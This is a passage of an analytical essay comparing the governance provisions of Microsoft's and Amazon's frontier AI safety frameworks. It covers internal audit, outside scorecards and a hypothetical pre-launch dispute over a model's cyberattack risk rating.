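Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) argues that internal auditors, the third line, could find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett also warns that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that audits only work if the auditors can recognise a bad practice. An auditor with a background in finance may not know when a test of whether a model helps with bioweapons is too easy. Microsoft promises internal audit of its framework but doesn't say what expertise the auditors have.

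The three lines model's record in banking is a reason for caution. After the financial crisis, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that the model had given banks a "wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities were blurred and that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. Having three lines on paper doesn't prove that anyone can stop a bad decision. But the Commission's point about status also favors using existing bodies, because an established executive is harder to ignore than a new officer.

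### How outsiders have graded the frameworks

Few evaluators cover both companies. METR describes the two frameworks without scoring them. It credits all twelve developers in its comparison with some provision for accountability, so the comparison can't show whose provisions are stronger. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, covered Microsoft but not Amazon when it started in 2024. The Future of Life Institute's findings on decision authority concern five other companies.

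Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. One researcher scored each company on the governance criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and two others reviewed the scores. Rules for decisions make up a quarter of the governance score. Audit, oversight, and advice and challenge count for a fifth each, and culture and transparency together make up the rest.

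| Criterion | Microsoft | Amazon | Highest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owners for each risk | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Management risk committee | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Executive risk officer | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Internal audit | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| External audit | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 75% | 0% | 90% |
| Public description of governance | 90% | 75% | 90% |
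| **Governance overall** | **25%** | **21%** | **49%** |

Both companies score close to the 20% median for governance and exactly at the 18% median for the whole assessment. Their scores vary widely between criteria. Microsoft got the top mark for describing its governance publicly, and both companies got 75% for their rules on go/no-go decisions.

A company can earn these high marks without telling outsiders who the approver is. It earns them for describing a procedure and who takes part in it, which it can do without giving names or ranks. "Senior leadership" was enough for Amazon to earn 75%.

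The four-point gap between Microsoft and Amazon isn't meaningful either. The graders gave Amazon zero for risk culture and zero for encouraging staff to speak up, saying its framework mentioned neither. But the framework's security appendix describes staff training, a "no blame" principle and a rule that employees should escalate when in doubt. The graders may have ignored these passages because they cover security in general. If Amazon had received 50% on both criteria, its governance score would have risen to about 25%, level with Microsoft's.

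Microsoft's score is also out of date, because the graders used the 2025 text. They praised its six-monthly reviews, which Microsoft has since made annual. They found no risk modelling, which the 2026 text describes. A new assessment would probably raise Microsoft's 7% for identifying risks, while its governance score could rise or fall.

Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that they assessed the frameworks, not what the companies do. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance with 38%. However, many of their criteria match practices that had broad support in an expert survey led by Schuett.

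G42, which earned the 90% for a risk committee, has a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Their titles suggest that they also have other work, so the company appears to have created a dedicated committee without hiring a dedicated safety executive. Microsoft already has a Chief Responsible AI Officer and a general counsel, and could set up a similar board by adding one paragraph to its framework.

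The scores offer little support for the idea that experience in corporate governance leads to clear frameworks. Google and Meta are also large companies with established governance, but Google DeepMind scored only 12% and Meta 15%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may not have prioritized applying their experience to their frameworks or communicating it there. If that is right, existing bodies may be doing good work that the scores don't reflect. But the public couldn't rely on that work, because a company can change an unpublished arrangement without outsiders noticing.

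### A dispute a week before launch

Suppose a company plans to launch a model called Elm next Friday. Testers ask it 20 times to find an unknown flaw in file-sharing software that many hospitals use and to write a program that exploits the flaw to shut down a hospital's network. It succeeds three times. The testers conclude that Elm has crossed the company's risk threshold, which is a high rating at Microsoft and the Critical Capability Threshold for cyberattacks at Amazon.

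The head of model development disagrees for two reasons. The testers gave Elm a specialised debugging tool that most amateurs wouldn't think of using. And a free model that anyone can download is supposedly almost as good at the same task.

The first argument largely fails under both companies' rules, which direct testers to find the most a model can do. If attackers could get the debugging tool, the testers were right to use it.

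The second argument is legitimate, because both companies consider how much a model adds to existing tools. By Tuesday, the testers have given the free model the same 20 attempts, and it has succeeded once. With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and one could easily be luck. Neither company has published a number for how large a difference must be to count as material.

| Question | Microsoft | Amazon |
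|---|---|---|
| Whose rating counts while they disagree? | No rule | No rule |
| Must anyone tell senior executives now? | No explicit duty | Yes, if the rule covers any test result over the threshold |
| Can Elm launch if the testers' rating stands? | Only after safeguards bring it down to medium or low | Only with appropriate safeguards |
| Can Elm launch if the development head's rating stands? | Yes, perhaps without executive approval | Yes, after a review during the launch process |
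| Who makes the final decision on the safeguards? | Executive Officers or their delegates | Senior leadership |
| What if those people disagree? | No rule | No rule |

Amazon has the better rule for getting the dispute out of the development team. Read literally, its escalation rule requires the testers to have already told the Chief Security Officer about Elm's three successes, regardless of what the development head thinks. Amazon also promises not to deploy a model without safeguards once an evaluation "indicates" that the model has reached a threshold. The testers could argue that this has already happened, so Amazon can't launch Elm until it has dealt with the risk. The development head could answer that, by Amazon's own account, one evaluation usually isn't enough to decide. Amazon doesn't say who chooses between these readings, and if the testers work in the model's own organisation,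 the development head might be their boss.

At Microsoft the development head has a better chance of getting a rating lowered without the Executive Officers knowing. Nobody has to tell them about a disputed rating during the dispute, and if the final rating is medium, they might never see the case. If the file does reach them, the testers' notes on the evaluation's validity could explain why 20 attempts weren't enough. The executives' duty to check for good faith also gives them a reason to ask why a high rating became a medium one.

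If the testers' rating stands, both companies require safeguards and another round of tests, regardless of the launch date. If Elm fails again on Thursday, it can't be released on Friday. But neither company sets a minimum time for this work, so a team could add a filter on Wednesday, test it briefly overnight and ask for approval the next morning.

A serious disagreement would probably reach Satya Nadella or Andy Jassy, because disputes between senior executives usually go to the CEO. Neither framework requires this, and outsiders would have no way of knowing it had happened.

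Appointing a safety officer would settle the matter only if the officer had the authority to decide. Microsoft and Amazon could instead let the stricter rating stand until both sides agree, which would require no new staff. Under that rule, Elm would miss its Friday launch, and the testers could run each model another 200 times.
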